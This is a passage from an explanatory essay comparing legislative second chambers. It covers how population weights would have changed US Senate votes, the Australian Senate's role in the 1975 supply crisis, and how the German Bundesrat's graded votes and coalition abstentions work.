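Johnson and Miller applied the weights to 804 votes from 1961 to 2019 that *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication covering Congress, had selected as the most important of each year. The outcome would have changed in 138 votes, or 17.2 percent. Of the 500 votes that succeeded, 76 would have failed, and 62 of the 304 that failed would have succeeded.

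To find out who benefited, they looked at the 94 reversals in which the president's position was known.

| President's party | Reversals | Towards the president's position | Away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 33 | 23 | 10 |
| Republican | 61 | 6 | 55 |

If the president's position represents his party's, 78 of the 94 reversals would have helped the Democrats. The pattern was already strong under Nixon, who would have lost 10 of the 11 reversed votes, but it developed later under Democratic presidents. Only 9 of 17 reversals would have helped Kennedy, Johnson and Carter, compared with 14 of 16 for Clinton and Obama. The partisan effect of equal seats depends on which party small states prefer at the time.

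On abortion and gun control bills, the Democratic position gained about seven votes on average, while vote totals on disaster relief bills hardly changed. Johnson and Miller link the result on guns to urban voters, who tend to be liberal on the issue and live disproportionately in underrepresented states.

This recount holds everything except the weights constant. With different weights, party leaders would have brought different bills to the floor and senators would have negotiated different terms. Some of the 62 measures that appear to succeed might never have come to a vote, or the president might have vetoed them. Johnson and Miller acknowledge that their thought experiment changes more than historians usually allow in a counterfactual. They also deliberately chose contested votes, so 17.2 percent is not an estimate for all Senate business.

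Another limitation of the weights is that they give all of a large state's extra votes to the two senators it actually elected. If both belonged to the same party, that party gets all of them, although a larger delegation might well have included members of the other party. This probably exaggerates some of the swings, in a direction that depends on which large states each party held in a given year.

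### Whose votes weigh less

Black and Latino Americans are concentrated in the most populous states. Johnson and Miller note that the twelve largest contain 64.3 percent of Black Americans and 75.4 percent of Latinos. Senators can therefore form a majority without votes from any state with a sizeable Black or Latino population.

In *One Person, How Many Votes?*, Kennedy-Shaffer (2025) measured the effect for several groups using the censuses of 2000, 2010 and 2020. Because every state has two senators, a group's share of Senate representation is the average of its population shares in the 50 states. The group's weight is this average divided by its share of the national population, so a weight of one means proportional representation. In 2020 rural residents were 20 percent of the national population but averaged 27.6 percent across the states, which gave them a weight of 1.378.

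| Group in 2020 | Weight in the Senate | Weight in the House |
|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | 1.138 | 1.004 |
| Black, not Hispanic | 0.842 | 0.997 |
| Asian, not Hispanic | 0.753 | 0.989 |
| Hispanic | 0.674 | 0.995 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, not Hispanic | 2.208 | 0.995 |
| Rural residents | 1.378 | 1.023 |
| Urban residents | 0.905 | 0.994 |
| Households that rent | 0.939 | 1.000 |
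| Owners with a mortgage | 1.017 | 1.001 |
| Owners without a mortgage | 1.073 | 0.999 |

An urban resident had about two thirds of a rural resident's representation in the Senate. Urban Americans' total loss was equivalent to removing 25 million people from the population. Differences by home ownership were much smaller, and those by age and sex were smaller still.

The order of the groups stayed nearly the same over the three censuses. Hispanic residents became somewhat less underrepresented, while Asian residents and renters became more underrepresented.

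Kennedy-Shaffer counts residents, including children and others who cannot vote, and does not treat these weights as measures of power. American Indians and Alaska Natives have the highest weight because many live in states with few people, such as Alaska, but they are not a majority in any state and may not be able to elect the senators they prefer. Members of a group also do not all want the same policies.

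In 2024, Sarah Melotte argued in the *Daily Yonder*, a rural news site, that rural voters had no disproportionate power in the Senate because overrepresented states were no more rural than average. Kennedy-Shaffer objects that her comparison gives every state equal weight. Rhode Island is urban and overrepresented, but it has far fewer urban residents than California, Florida or New Jersey, which are all underrepresented. Counting people is the better way to measure how much representation each person has.

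### Equal seats and the 60-vote rule

The obstruction that critics often blame on equal seats also depends on the filibuster, the practice of preventing a vote by continuing debate. Ending debate on most bills requires 60 senators, while before 1975 it required two thirds of those voting. This requirement comes from the Senate's own rules rather than the Constitution. It no longer applies to nominations, and a special procedure exempts certain budget bills.

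Calculating the minimum population share under each combination of rules separates the two effects. The figures for equal seats use the 2020 census and count a state's whole population as represented by its senators. The figures for proportional seats assume a chamber of 100 seats, each representing one percent of the population.

| Seats | Votes needed | Smallest population that can pass a bill | Smallest population that can block one |
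|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 51 | 51% | 50% |
| Proportional | 60 | 60% | 41% |
| Equal by state | 51 | 18% | 16% |
| Equal by state | 60 | 24% | 11% |

The 16 percent figure applies only if the vice president does not break a tie in favour of the bill. Equal seats account for most of the difference between 50 and 11 percent. The 60-vote rule makes it easier to block a bill in either kind of chamber, but harder for senators from small states to pass one on their own. None of these extreme coalitions is likely to form, because the smallest states include Vermont and Hawaii, which usually elect Democrats, as well as Wyoming and Idaho, which usually elect Republicans.

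Some of the votes in Johnson and Miller's recount help separate the effect of equal seats from that of the 60-vote rule. Seven of the 36 nominations they examined, all made by Republican presidents, would have failed. The Senate confirmed Clarence Thomas to the Supreme Court by 52 to 48, which becomes 48 to 52 under the recount's weights. The 60-vote rule cannot explain these results, because a nomination needs only a simple majority in the final vote. Three failed attempts to override a presidential veto would have succeeded, including one to save the Civil Rights Act of 1990. The two-thirds threshold for an override is set by the Constitution itself.

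The effects are harder to separate for ordinary bills. Johnson and Miller used the higher threshold whenever a filibuster was involved, but senators might have filibustered different bills if their votes had carried different weights. They are therefore more confident that the 76 successful votes would have failed than that the 62 failed votes would have succeeded.

Equal representation of states and the Senate's 60-vote rule may both have affected the economic stimulus law of 2009. In the final version, Congress distributed 65 percent of the additional money for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, by a formula that gave population relatively little weight. Unemployment rates determined the other 35 percent, and the Senate had wanted only 20 percent to depend on them. The Monkey Cage's *The (Ever) Powerful Ladies from Maine* (2009) attributes small states' advantage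 in the law to the combination of unequal representation and Senate rules. Maine's two senators, Olympia Snowe and Susan Collins, were among the three Republicans whose support the bill needed to reach 60 votes. But the third, Arlen Specter, represented Pennsylvania, one of the largest states, and a senator whose vote is decisive can demand large concessions whatever the size of the state.

The 60-vote rule can also protect the majority of the people, because a party that represents more people but has fewer senators can use it to block a bill that would otherwise pass. If the Senate abolished the rule but kept equal seats for each state, a majority of senators could pass bills more easily, whether or not they represented most Americans.

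## The Australian Senate and the crisis of 1975

Australia's Constitution, in force since 1901, combines an American-style Senate with British cabinet government. Every state has the same number of senators, and a bill normally needs the consent of both chambers. But the prime minister holds office only with majority support in the lower chamber, the House of Representatives. If the US Senate refuses a budget, the president still serves out his term. When the Australian Senate refused money in October 1975 to a government that the House still supported, it was unclear what should happen next.

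### Equal seats and nearly equal powers

Each of the six original states has twelve senators, and the two mainland territories have two each, for a total of 76. State senators serve six years, and normally only half of them face election at a time.

According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australia's population grows 1.4% in March 2026* (2026), New South Wales had 8,670,100 residents and Tasmania 580,700, a ratio of 14.9 to 1. These figures give the Senate a malapportionment index of about 30 percent. Tasmania, South Australia, Western Australia and the territories have 40 seats, a majority, but 23 percent of the population. A simple majority in the US Senate can represent 18 percent, so the two chambers are fairly similar by this measure.

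The Senate's powers are almost equal to those of the House. The Parliament of Australia's *Powers of the Parliament* gives the exceptions, which are in section 53 of the Constitution. Bills that impose taxes or appropriate public money cannot start in the Senate, and the Senate may not amend tax bills or bills that fund the government's ordinary annual work. It may ask the House to amend them, and it may refuse to pass them.

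### How proportional election changes the effect of equal seats

Since 1949 Australians have elected senators by the single transferable vote, a form of proportional representation in which voters rank parties or candidates. To win, a candidate needs a quota of votes. When a state fills six seats, the quota is just over one seventh of the vote, or 14.3 percent, which is the smallest share that no more than six candidates can reach. Votes above the quota pass to the voters' next choices. If seats remain unfilled, officials exclude the candidate with the fewest votes, pass those votes on in the same way, and repeat.

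*The Senate results* (Green, 2026) describes how four parties shared the six Senate seats contested in New South Wales in 2025. Labor began with 2.63 quotas, the Coalition (an alliance of the Liberal and National parties) with 2.06, the Greens with 0.78 and the right-wing party One Nation with 0.42. Labor and the Coalition won two seats each, and the Greens reached a quota with votes from excluded candidates. One Nation then overtook Labor's third candidate and won the last seat by 17,326 votes, helped by Coalition voters' preferences.

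Under the earlier voting system, the leading party in a state usually won every Senate seat there. After the 1913 election, the Liberals controlled the House by 38 seats to 37, but Labor had 29 senators to the Liberals' 7. Each state had the same number of senators then too, so equal representation alone did not determine how closely the Senate matched the voters.

The table compares the two chambers at the last two elections. The House figures come from Hawker Britton's *The 2022 Australian Federal Election Results* (2022) and The Nightly's *Party totals*. The Senate figures come from Green and the Australian Electoral Commission's *First preferences by Senate group* (2022). The last column applies the malapportionment formula to parties instead of units, giving the share of seats that would have to change hands for the parties' seat shares to match their shares of first-preference votes.

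| Election | Labor | Coalition | Greens | All others | Seats out of proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 2022, 151 seats | 33% of votes, 77 seats | 36%, 58 | 12%, 4 | 19%, 12 | 21% |
| Senate 2022, 40 seats | 30% of votes, 15 seats | 34%, 15 | 13%, 6 | 23%, 4 | 13% |
| House 2025, 150 seats | 35% of votes, 94 seats | 32%, 43 | 12%, 1 | 21%, 12 | 28% |
| Senate 2025, 40 seats | 35% of votes, 16 seats | 30%, 13 | 12%, 6 | 23%, 5 | 11% |

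The Senate result was closer to the national vote both times, even though the states have unequal populations. Comparing seats with first preferences makes the House look somewhat less representative than it is, because House voters rank the candidates and Labor won many seats with the help of voters who ranked someone else first. But the Greens won a similar number of votes in both chambers, and in 2025 they won one House seat and six Senate seats.

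Equal seats also did little to favour any large party. If each state's 2025 Senate vote counts equally, Labor's average share is 35.4 percent, compared with 35.1 percent nationally. The Greens gain about one percentage point, the Coalition loses about one, and One Nation's share stays the same. These parties have fairly similar support in large and small states. Equal seats would matter more if their support differed more between the two, but a party that led narrowly in Tasmania would still win only two or three of the six seats there.

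Equal seats help a party whose voters live mainly in a small state. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *First preferences by Senate group* (2025), Legalise Cannabis Australia won 553,163 votes nationally and the Jacqui Lambie Network won 166,085. Only Lambie's party won a seat, because it had 7.3 percent of the vote in Tasmania and received enough preferences there.

Proportional election makes it hard for any government to control the Senate. After the 2022 election, Labor needed the support of either the Coalition, or the Greens plus one other senator, to pass a bill. When the new Senate met in 2025, Labor's 29 senators and the Greens' 10 made a bare majority of 39. The second veto therefore often belongs to small parties, which may have no particular connection with small states.

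### Section 57 and its double dissolutions

The drafters of the Constitution expected the two chambers to disagree and provided a procedure for it in section 57:

1. The House passes a bill, and the Senate rejects it, fails to pass it or insists on amendments that the House will not accept.
2. After at least three months, the House passes the bill again and the Senate again refuses.
3. The Governor-General, who represents the monarch, may dissolve both chambers at once, except in the last six months of the House's term. This is a double dissolution, and every senator faces election.
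4. If the new House passes the bill and the new Senate refuses it, the Governor-General may call a joint sitting of both chambers.
5. The bill passes if more than half of all members of the two chambers vote for it.

The Constitution keeps the House about twice the size of the Senate, so the chamber based on population has most of the votes in a joint sitting. An earlier draft required a three-fifths majority at the joint sitting. The drafters changed this after the constitution bill failed in its first referendum in New South Wales, the most populous colony.

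*Relations with the House of Representatives*, a chapter of the Australian Senate's manual of procedure, describes section 57 as a concession by federalism to democracy. The section suspends the double majority only for the disputed bills, and only after voters have had a chance to replace both chambers. The chapter also notes that the High Court, Australia's highest court, has rejected the idea that the section exists to let the government prevail over the Senate.

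Governments have rarely obtained their bills this way.

| Year | Disputed bills | Election result | What happened to the bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 1 | Government lost | The new government dropped the bill |
| 1951 | 1 | Government won, with a Senate majority | It passed similar legislation instead |
| 1974 | 6 | Government won, without a Senate majority | A joint sitting passed all six |
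| 1975 | 21 | Caretaker government won both chambers | The bills were its opponents', and it did not pursue them |
| 1983 | 13 | Government lost | The new government dropped the bills |
| 1987 | 1 | Government won, without a Senate majority | It abandoned the bill |
| 2016 | 3 | Government won, without a Senate majority | Parliament later passed amended versions |

A double dissolution makes it easier for small parties to win seats because each state elects twelve senators instead of six, which lowers the quota from one seventh of the vote to one thirteenth, or 7.7 percent. The 2016 double dissolution election produced 20 senators from outside the two main parties, a record at the time.

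Prime ministers have also used the section for purposes other than passing the disputed bill. In 1914 Joseph Cook told the Governor-General that his government had pushed two short bills through the House to meet the conditions for a dissolution. Later governments accumulated rejected bills until an election suited them. In 1983 the Governor-General remarked that a considerable time had passed since the Senate refused the bills before him.

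### The joint sitting of 1974

Gough Whitlam's Labor government took office in December 1972, after 23 years of Coalition rule, with a majority in the House but only 26 of the 60 senators. In April 1974 the opposition announced that it would hold up supply, the money for running the government, until Whitlam agreed to an election for the House. Its immediate complaint was that he had appointed an opposition senator from Queensland as ambassador to Ireland, which would open an extra Senate seat that Labor might win. Whitlam responded with a double dissolution based on six bills.

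Three of the bills dealt with elections and representation, including one to give the territories seats in the Senate. Two would establish national health insurance, and the last would create a public authority for petroleum and minerals.

Labor won the election by 66 seats to 61 in the House but had only 29 of the 60 senators, and the new Senate refused the bills again. The two chambers met together on 6 and 7 August and passed all six bills. Labor had 95 of the 187 members, one more than the 94 needed for a majority.

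The High Court later struck down the petroleum and minerals law. The House first passed the bill on 12 December 1973. The Senate received it the next day and adjourned the debate, then rejected it on 2 April 1974, nine days before the dissolution. The government counted the three months from December, but the court held that they ran from the Senate's refusal, because their purpose was to give the chambers time to settle their differences. It also held that the Senate had not failed to pass the bill merely by leaving it undecided on the day it arrived.

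The law on territory senators survived, so the joint sitting had enlarged the Senate from 60 members to 64 even though the Senate had refused the change. The four new seats added to the urgency of the next crisis.

### From the vacant seats to the dismissal

When a senator died or resigned, the state's parliament chose a replacement. By convention it chose someone from the same party, but the Constitution did not require this. In February 1975 Senator Lionel Murphy of New South Wales, Whitlam's Attorney-General, resigned to join the High Court. The state's Liberal premier, Tom Lewis, called it a "contrived vacancy", and the state parliament replaced Murphy with an independent, Cleaver Bunton. Bertie Milliner, a Labor senator from Queensland, died on 30 June. The Queensland parliament replaced him with Albert Field, who opposed Whitlam.

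The opposition now had 30 of the 60 senators. A legal challenge to Field's eligibility kept him away from the Senate, so the opposition could outvote the remaining 29. If a Labor senator had held Milliner's seat, the opposition could only have tied the vote. Because a tie defeats any motion in the Senate, the opposition could still have stopped the budget bills by openly rejecting them, but it could not have passed a motion to defer them.

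On 15 October Malcolm Fraser, who had led the opposition since March, announced that his senators would hold up the budget. The next day the Senate deferred the two main bills until the government agreed to an election. Whitlam refused to let the Senate decide when the House faced the voters. The House sent the bills again, and the Senate deferred them again on 23 October and in early November. Fraser offered to pass them if Whitlam would hold a general election before July 1976, but Whitlam rejected the offer.

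Whitlam's other possible way out was an election for half of the Senate. The territories' new senators and the vacant state seats might have given Labor enough votes to pass the budget. But state governors would have had to issue the writs for the election. The Governor-General, Sir John Kerr, also later wrote that he would have refused the election because it might not have ended the deadlock promptly.

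Section 57 could not resolve the budget dispute in time, because it requires a delay of three months between refusals and the government might have run out of money before then. But the Senate had twice refused 21 other bills, so the conditions for a double dissolution already existed.

On 11 November Whitlam and Fraser met at 9 am and failed to agree. During the lunch break Kerr dismissed Whitlam and made Fraser caretaker prime minister, on the understanding that Fraser would obtain supply and call an election. Nobody told the Senate, and Labor's leader there, Ken Wriedt, moved that it pass the budget bills, apparently unaware that they would fund Fraser's government. The Senate passed them by 2.24 pm. The House then voted no confidence in Fraser by 64 to 54 and asked Kerr to recall Whitlam. Kerr instead dissolved both chambers, using the 21 Labor bills as the legal ground.

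Fraser's coalition won the election of 13 December with 91 House seats to Labor's 36, and 35 of the 64 Senate seats. In 1977 voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires a replacement senator to come from the same party as the senator who left, where possible. The amendment did not change the Senate's power to refuse supply.

### Did the Senate break a convention?

Kerr argued that the Constitution plainly allowed the Senate to refuse money and that a prime minister who could not obtain it had to resign or advise an election. Sir Garfield Barwick, the Chief Justice and a former Liberal minister, took the same view in a letter of advice to Kerr dated 10 November. On this view, the Australian government needs both chambers to grant it money, while the British government answers only to the House of Commons.

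Whitlam's side relied on a convention, an unwritten rule that political leaders treat as binding. The House resolved on 16 October that the Constitution and its conventions gave it control over the supply of money to an elected government. The reasoning behind the convention is that a government can answer to only one chamber at a time. If different parties control two chambers that can each remove a government, there may be no party able to govern. A prime minister with a secure majority in the House could also face an early election whenever the opposition controlled the Senate and expected to win.

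The Senate's manual rejects the convention outright. The Parliament of Australia lists precedents, beginning in 1901, when the Senate held up supply until the government acknowledged that both chambers granted it. Upper houses in Victoria, South Australia and Tasmania had also denied supply to governments. Labor's own record also conflicts with the convention. In 1970 Murphy said that his party would oppose any money bill in the Senate whenever its principles required, and Whitlam announced that he intended to destroy the budget and the government that proposed it.

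These precedents support the Senate's legal power to block supply better than they support its use in 1975. The 1901 dispute concerned the Senate's role in granting money, not the government's survival. Labor's 1970 attempt failed by 25 votes to 23 on the main bill. In 1974 Whitlam chose to call an election before the Senate had finally refused the budget. Before 1975, therefore, no Senate had removed a federal government by withholding supply. But both main parties had claimed the right to do so when in opposition, so it is hard to argue that they both accepted a rule against it.

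The case against the Senate is stronger on fairness than on law. The opposition could defer the budget only because the Queensland parliament had not filled Milliner's seat with a senator who supported the government. Senators also risked less than members of the House. According to the Senate's own manual, refusing supply would have led to an election for the House alone if the Senate had not already rejected other bills twice. The senators who refused the money could then have kept their seats while every member of the House had to defend theirs. Fraser's large victory shows that voters preferred him by December, but it does not show that a Senate should be able to force an election.

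Much of the Senate's power came from what happens by default when it refuses to pass a measure. If the Senate refuses ordinary legislation, the existing law stays in force and the government carries on. If it refuses supply for long enough, the government cannot pay its bills. Parliament has not adopted either of two later proposals to limit the Senate's power. The first, a bill that Labor introduced in opposition, would have stopped the Senate from forcing an early House election. The Senate passed it in 1982, but Labor dropped it after winning office in 1983. The second, made in 1987, would have given the government the previous year's funding if the Senate rejected or failed to pass the new budget.

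### Whether senators vote by state or by party

The crisis of 1975 was a conflict between parties. Opposition senators from large and small states acted together to hold up the budget, and Labor senators from the same states opposed them. The joint sitting of 1974 had also divided 95 to 92 between Labor and everyone else.

The way senators win their seats encourages them to follow their party. A party decides the order of its candidates on the ballot paper, and Green reports that about 95 percent of voters chose a party's whole list between 1984 and 2013. A senator low on the list can easily lose. Perin Davey, the deputy leader of the Nationals, lost in 2025 because the Coalition's agreement put her third on its New South Wales list. Senators who ignore their party therefore risk their careers, whereas a state government has no direct way to remove them.

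Both main parties have nevertheless invoked the states when it suited them. In 1914 Labor's Senate majority protested that the double dissolution was an attack on a chamber that represented the states as such. In 1973 Coalition senators, then in opposition, postponed two bills on control of the seabed so that the states could consult one another. They said this was part of the Senate's role as a states' assembly.

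The seabed bills are the best evidence for state representation in this period, since all six premiers opposed them, including three from Labor. But the opposition also had a partisan reason to obstruct Whitlam. The evidence that state interests could override party loyalty would have been more convincing if Labor senators had broken with their government to support the Labor premiers.

Senators with their own local following are the most likely exceptions. An independent or a small party from one state can demand something for that state in return for a decisive vote, much as Lee's argument about the price of Senate votes would predict. Even in Tasmania, though, such senators are a minority. At each of its last three Senate elections, Tasmania chose two Labor senators, two Liberals, one Green and one candidate from Lambie's party. Ten of its current twelve senators were therefore elected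 for national parties, and those parties usually vote against one another.

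## The German Bundesrat and its graded votes

German voters elect the lower chamber, the Bundestag, but the second chamber, the Bundesrat, consists of ministers from the sixteen state governments. An Australian senator, by contrast, may oppose the government of her own state. Larger German states have more votes in the Bundesrat than smaller ones, but far fewer than they would have if votes were proportional to population.

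### Three to six votes

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, gives every state at least three votes. According to the Bundesrat's *Distribution of votes*, states with more than two million inhabitants have four, those with more than six million have five, and those with more than seven million have six. The total is 69. Most decisions need an absolute majority of 35, and constitutional amendments need 46.

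The table shows the results for seven states, using rounded population shares from Allen and Taagepera's *Seat allocation in federal second chambers* (2016) and a total population of 82 million. The last column gives the votes each state would have under their formula, explained below.

| State | Share of population | Votes | Votes per million residents | Votes under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
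| North Rhine-Westphalia | 22% | 6 | 0.33 | 8 |
| Bavaria | 15% | 6 | 0.49 | 7 |
| Hesse | 7.3% | 5 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Saxony | 6% | 4 | 0.81 | 4 |
| Brandenburg | 3.1% | 4 | 1.57 | 3 |
| Saarland | 1.3% | 3 | 2.81 | 2 |
| Bremen | 0.8% | 3 | 4.57 | 2 |

Bremen has almost 14 times as many votes per resident as North Rhine-Westphalia. If all states had equal votes, it would have more than 27 times as many. The graded scale also lowers the malapportionment index from about 35 percent to about 24 percent. The index for the Australian Senate is about 30 percent.

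Because the votes rise in steps, Saxony has the same number as Brandenburg, which has about half as many people. The top band has no upper population limit, so Lower Saxony and North Rhine-Westphalia each have six votes, although Lower Saxony has less than half as many people.

The Bundesrat describes the scale as a compromise that prevents the large states from outmanoeuvring the others and the small states from outvoting the large ones. The four largest states have about 59 percent of the people but only 24 votes, so they cannot pass anything alone. But the ten smallest, with about 28 percent of the people, have 36 votes, enough to outvote the other six. That is the smallest share of the population whose states can form a majority, and it is higher than the 23 percent in Australia or the 18 percent in the United States.

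The four largest states can together block a constitutional amendment, because the others have only 45 votes. Each of the four received its sixth vote at reunification in 1990. Without it, they would have lost this veto when the smaller eastern states joined.

### Two formulas for second chambers

Allen and Taagepera examined 21 federal second chambers and found that only Germany's and Canada's clearly compromised between equal and proportional representation. Political scientists have proposed one formula for a second chamber's total size and another for dividing its seats.

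The formula for total size comes from Taagepera and Recchia (2002), in *The size of second chambers and European assemblies*. They reasoned that a chamber representing *N* units needs at least *N* seats, but should not need more than the *F* seats of the lower chamber. Without further information, their best guess was the geometric mean of these limits:

$$S = \sqrt{NF}$$

This matched the average of 28 countries well, but it does not fit Germany or Canada. With 16 states and the 662 Bundestag members they counted, the Bundesrat should have had about 103 votes, but it had 68 at the time. Canada's 12 provinces and territories and 301 lower-chamber members imply a Senate of about 60, but it had 104.

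To divide the seats, Allen and Taagepera used a formula that Henri Theil had proposed in 1969. A unit with population $P_i$ receives

$$S_i = S\,\frac{P_i^{\,n}}{\sum_k P_k^{\,n}}$$

If *n* is 0, every unit has the same number of seats, and if *n* is 1, seats are proportional to population. Setting *n* at 0.5 gives the square-root rule. Allen and Taagepera instead calculated *n* from the number of units *T*, the number of seats *S* and the total population *P*:

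$$n = \frac{1/\log T - 1/\log S}{1/\log T - 1/\log P}$$

If a chamber has only as many seats as units, each unit must get one, so *n* is 0. If it had as many seats as people, everyone could represent themselves, so *n* would be 1. Between these extremes, a bigger chamber can follow population more closely without leaving small units unrepresented. For two units of nine million and one million people, the formula gives the larger unit 3 of 4 seats, but 354 of 400.

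For Germany the formula gives an exponent of 0.41. The exponent that best fits the actual votes is 0.28, so the Bundesrat is closer to equality than the formula predicts. Applying the formula would move only three votes. North Rhine-Westphalia would gain two and Bavaria one, while Bremen, Saarland and Brandenburg would each lose one. The square-root rule would move six votes.

In Canada the predicted exponent of 0.53 is closer to the fitted 0.49, but the formula is much less accurate for individual provinces. Applying it would move 16 of the 105 seats. British Columbia has 13 percent of the population and six senators, while Nova Scotia has 3 percent and ten. The founding provinces obtained more generous allocations than those that joined later, and no formula based on population alone can reproduce that difference.

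Allen and Taagepera's formula offers a federation a consistent way to balance people and territory if its members have already agreed on that aim. They do not argue that a federation ought to pursue it.

### Why coalition governments abstain

A state's ministers must cast all its votes the same way. According to *Spicker 29 Bundesrat chronologisch*, a guide from Germany's civic education agency (bpb), every state cabinet has to agree on a position on every agenda item before each session. One minister then usually votes for the whole state. The state's opposition parties have no say in the vote.

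Most German state governments are coalitions, and parties that govern together in a state may oppose each other nationally. For instance, a regional party may be the junior partner of a party in the federal government but not want to help pass that government's laws. Coalition agreements therefore commonly require the state to abstain if the partners disagree.

An abstention has the same effect as a no, because a motion needs 35 votes in favour however many states take part. The Bundesrat's *Plenary Session Voting* explains that the president of the chamber generally counts only the votes in favour. When coalition partners disagree and their state abstains, the partner who opposes the motion gets the effect of a no, while the partner who supports it gives up the state's votes but keeps the coalition together.

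### Brandenburg's split vote in 2002

Gerhard Schröder's federal government, a coalition of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens, wanted a new immigration law. Arndt and Nickel, in *Federalism Revisited*, call it one of the major projects of Schröder's first term. The Bundestag passed it on 1 March 2002, and the Bundesrat voted three weeks later.

The SPD and the conservative Christian Democrats (CDU) governed Brandenburg under a coalition agreement that required the state to abstain. Jörg Schönbohm, the CDU interior minister, warned in the debate that if the SPD broke the agreement, he would vote no to invalidate the state's votes. The roll call appears in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 2002* (2002).

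| Response | States | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Berlin, Lower Saxony, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, North Rhine-Westphalia, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saxony-Anhalt, Schleswig-Holstein | 31 |
| No | Bavaria, Saarland, Saxony, Thuringia | 17 |
| Abstention | Baden-Württemberg, Bremen, Hamburg, Hesse | 17 |
| Disputed | Brandenburg | 4 |

When the clerk called Brandenburg, the SPD minister Alwin Ziel answered yes and Schönbohm answered no. The president of the Bundesrat, Klaus Wowereit of the SPD, noted that the state had not voted uniformly. He asked its premier, Manfred Stolpe, also of the SPD, how Brandenburg voted. Stolpe said yes. Schönbohm called out that Wowereit knew his view, but Wowereit recorded a yes, which brought the total to exactly 35.

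Six state governments took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which declared the law void. The court held that any member present can contradict the colleague who casts a state's votes, and that a premier's rank within the state does not matter in the Bundesrat. The Bundesrat's president may ask for clarification if a state's vote is unclear, but here nothing was unclear, because Schönbohm had announced his intention in advance. Even if Wowereit had been entitled to ask, he should have put the question to Schönbohm as well.

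Two of the eight judges dissented. They agreed that a split vote is invalid, but thought Wowereit's question had opened a new round of voting, in which Stolpe said yes and Schönbohm did not clearly vote no. That reading gives little weight to Schönbohm's speech and to his interruption after Stolpe's answer.

Under the ruling, a single minister in the chamber can invalidate a state's votes by dissenting. A premier could leave that minister out of the delegation, but would risk breaking up the coalition. With abstention clauses, both coalition partners can avoid this conflict.

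The absolute majority requirement mattered as much as the block vote. Without Brandenburg, the law had 31 votes in favour and 17 against. It would have passed if the Bundesrat had compared yes votes with no votes, although some abstaining states might then have voted differently.

### Laws that need consent and laws that do not

The Bundesrat can reject a law outright only if the Basic Law requires its consent. The Bundestag describes the two chambers as equally strong for these consent laws. The Bundesrat can only object to other laws, and the Bundestag can override the objection with an absolute majority of its members. If two thirds of the Bundesrat's votes supported the objection, the Bundestag needs two thirds as well. A federal government normally has an absolute majority in the Bundestag, so an ordinary objection delays its laws but rarely stops them.

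An abstention counts against a consent law, because the states vote on whether to approve it. It helps other laws through, because the states vote on whether to request mediation or to object. In February 2024 Bavaria abstained on a law about the use of health data that did not need consent, and the Bundesrat let it pass without mediation. The Bavarian State Government's *Abstimmungsverhalten BY 1041. BR-Sitzung am 02.02.2024* (2024) gives the coalition agreement as the reason for the abstention.

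The immigration law needed the Bundesrat's consent because parts of it set administrative procedures for state authorities. Under the rules at the time, a few such provisions gave the Bundesrat a veto over the whole law. They were the most common reason a law needed consent, since the states carry out most federal laws.

A constitutional reform in 2006 weakened the connection. States may now normally replace federal procedures with their own, and a law needs consent only if it forbids this. The share of federal laws needing consent fell from a little over half before the reform to around 40 percent since. It did not fall further partly because the reform also began to require consent for laws that oblige the states to pay for benefits or services.

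The Bundesrat's *Plenarprotokoll 1052* (2025), the record of its session on 21 March 2025, has examples of both. A law on chimney sweeps and other trades needed consent because of its administrative procedures. Laws on child sexual abuse and on the pay of legal guardians needed it because of their cost to the states.

The reform did not change how the Bundesrat counts abstentions. A dispute over a federal police law in 2008 revived proposals to change the voting rule, but the Bundesrat still requires an absolute majority.

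### The mediation committee

If the chambers disagree, a mediation committee can look for a compromise. The Bundesrat must convene the committee before objecting to a law. For consent laws, the Bundestag and the federal government can also convene it.

The committee has 32 members, 16 from each chamber. The Bundestag's members reflect the strength of its parties, while each state sends one member from the Bundesrat. Bremen and North Rhine-Westphalia therefore have one vote each on the committee, although they have three and six in the Bundesrat. State governments cannot instruct their committee members, so these members are freer to bargain than they are in the Bundesrat.

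The committee can only make a proposal. If it proposes changes to a law, the Bundestag has to vote again, and a consent law still needs 35 votes in the Bundesrat. The members may be free to bargain, but their agreement has little effect unless the state governments support it.

How often the chambers use the committee depends on which parties control them. They called on it about a hundred times between 2002 and 2005, when the SPD and Greens governed nationally and the CDU and its allies were strong in the states. Between 2013 and 2017, when the CDU and SPD governed together, they used it only a few times. Most bills that reach the committee eventually pass in some form. After the 2002 ruling, the SPD and CDU negotiated a new immigration law in the committee, and it took effect in January 2005.

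### Does the opposition use the Bundesrat to block laws?

*Decision of the German Constitutional Court on the Immigration Act* describes a common complaint that parties use the states' powers to continue their opposition in another chamber. It adds that the Constitutional Court encouraged this by letting the states refuse consent for any reason.

The 2002 vote supports the complaint. The SPD led every government that clearly voted yes, while the CDU or its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, governed alone in all four states that voted no. All the abstaining states had coalitions. Graded votes determined how much each state counted, but the governing party was a much better guide than size to how a state voted. Populous Bavaria voted with small Saarland, and North Rhine-Westphalia with much smaller Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania.

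Most laws still pass without such a conflict. On 21 March 2025, the Bundesrat dealt with six laws from the Bundestag. It consented to the four that needed its consent and did not request mediation on the other two. Since 1949, final refusals by the Bundesrat have stopped at most a few percent of laws.

The low number of refusals can understate the Bundesrat's influence. A federal government that expects to lose may change a bill before introducing it, or drop it, and neither case is counted as a refusal. Routine laws also make up much of the total. The evidence is therefore against a general blockade, but it is consistent with an opposition that uses its votes to force changes to a government's most important laws.

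Some of those changes may reflect the interests of the states. State governments have to administer federal laws and often pay for them, so a minister can have good reason to object to a bill from her own party. The vote alone does not show whether a state opposed a federal government out of party loyalty or concern for its own budget.

### The debt-brake vote of March 2025

The most important of the six laws was a constitutional amendment to loosen the debt brake, which limits government borrowing. The CDU/CSU and SPD, which were negotiating a coalition after the February election, wanted the outgoing Bundestag to pass it because they feared that far-left and far-right parties could block it in the new Bundestag. The Bundesrat has no electoral terms, so the federal election had not changed its membership.

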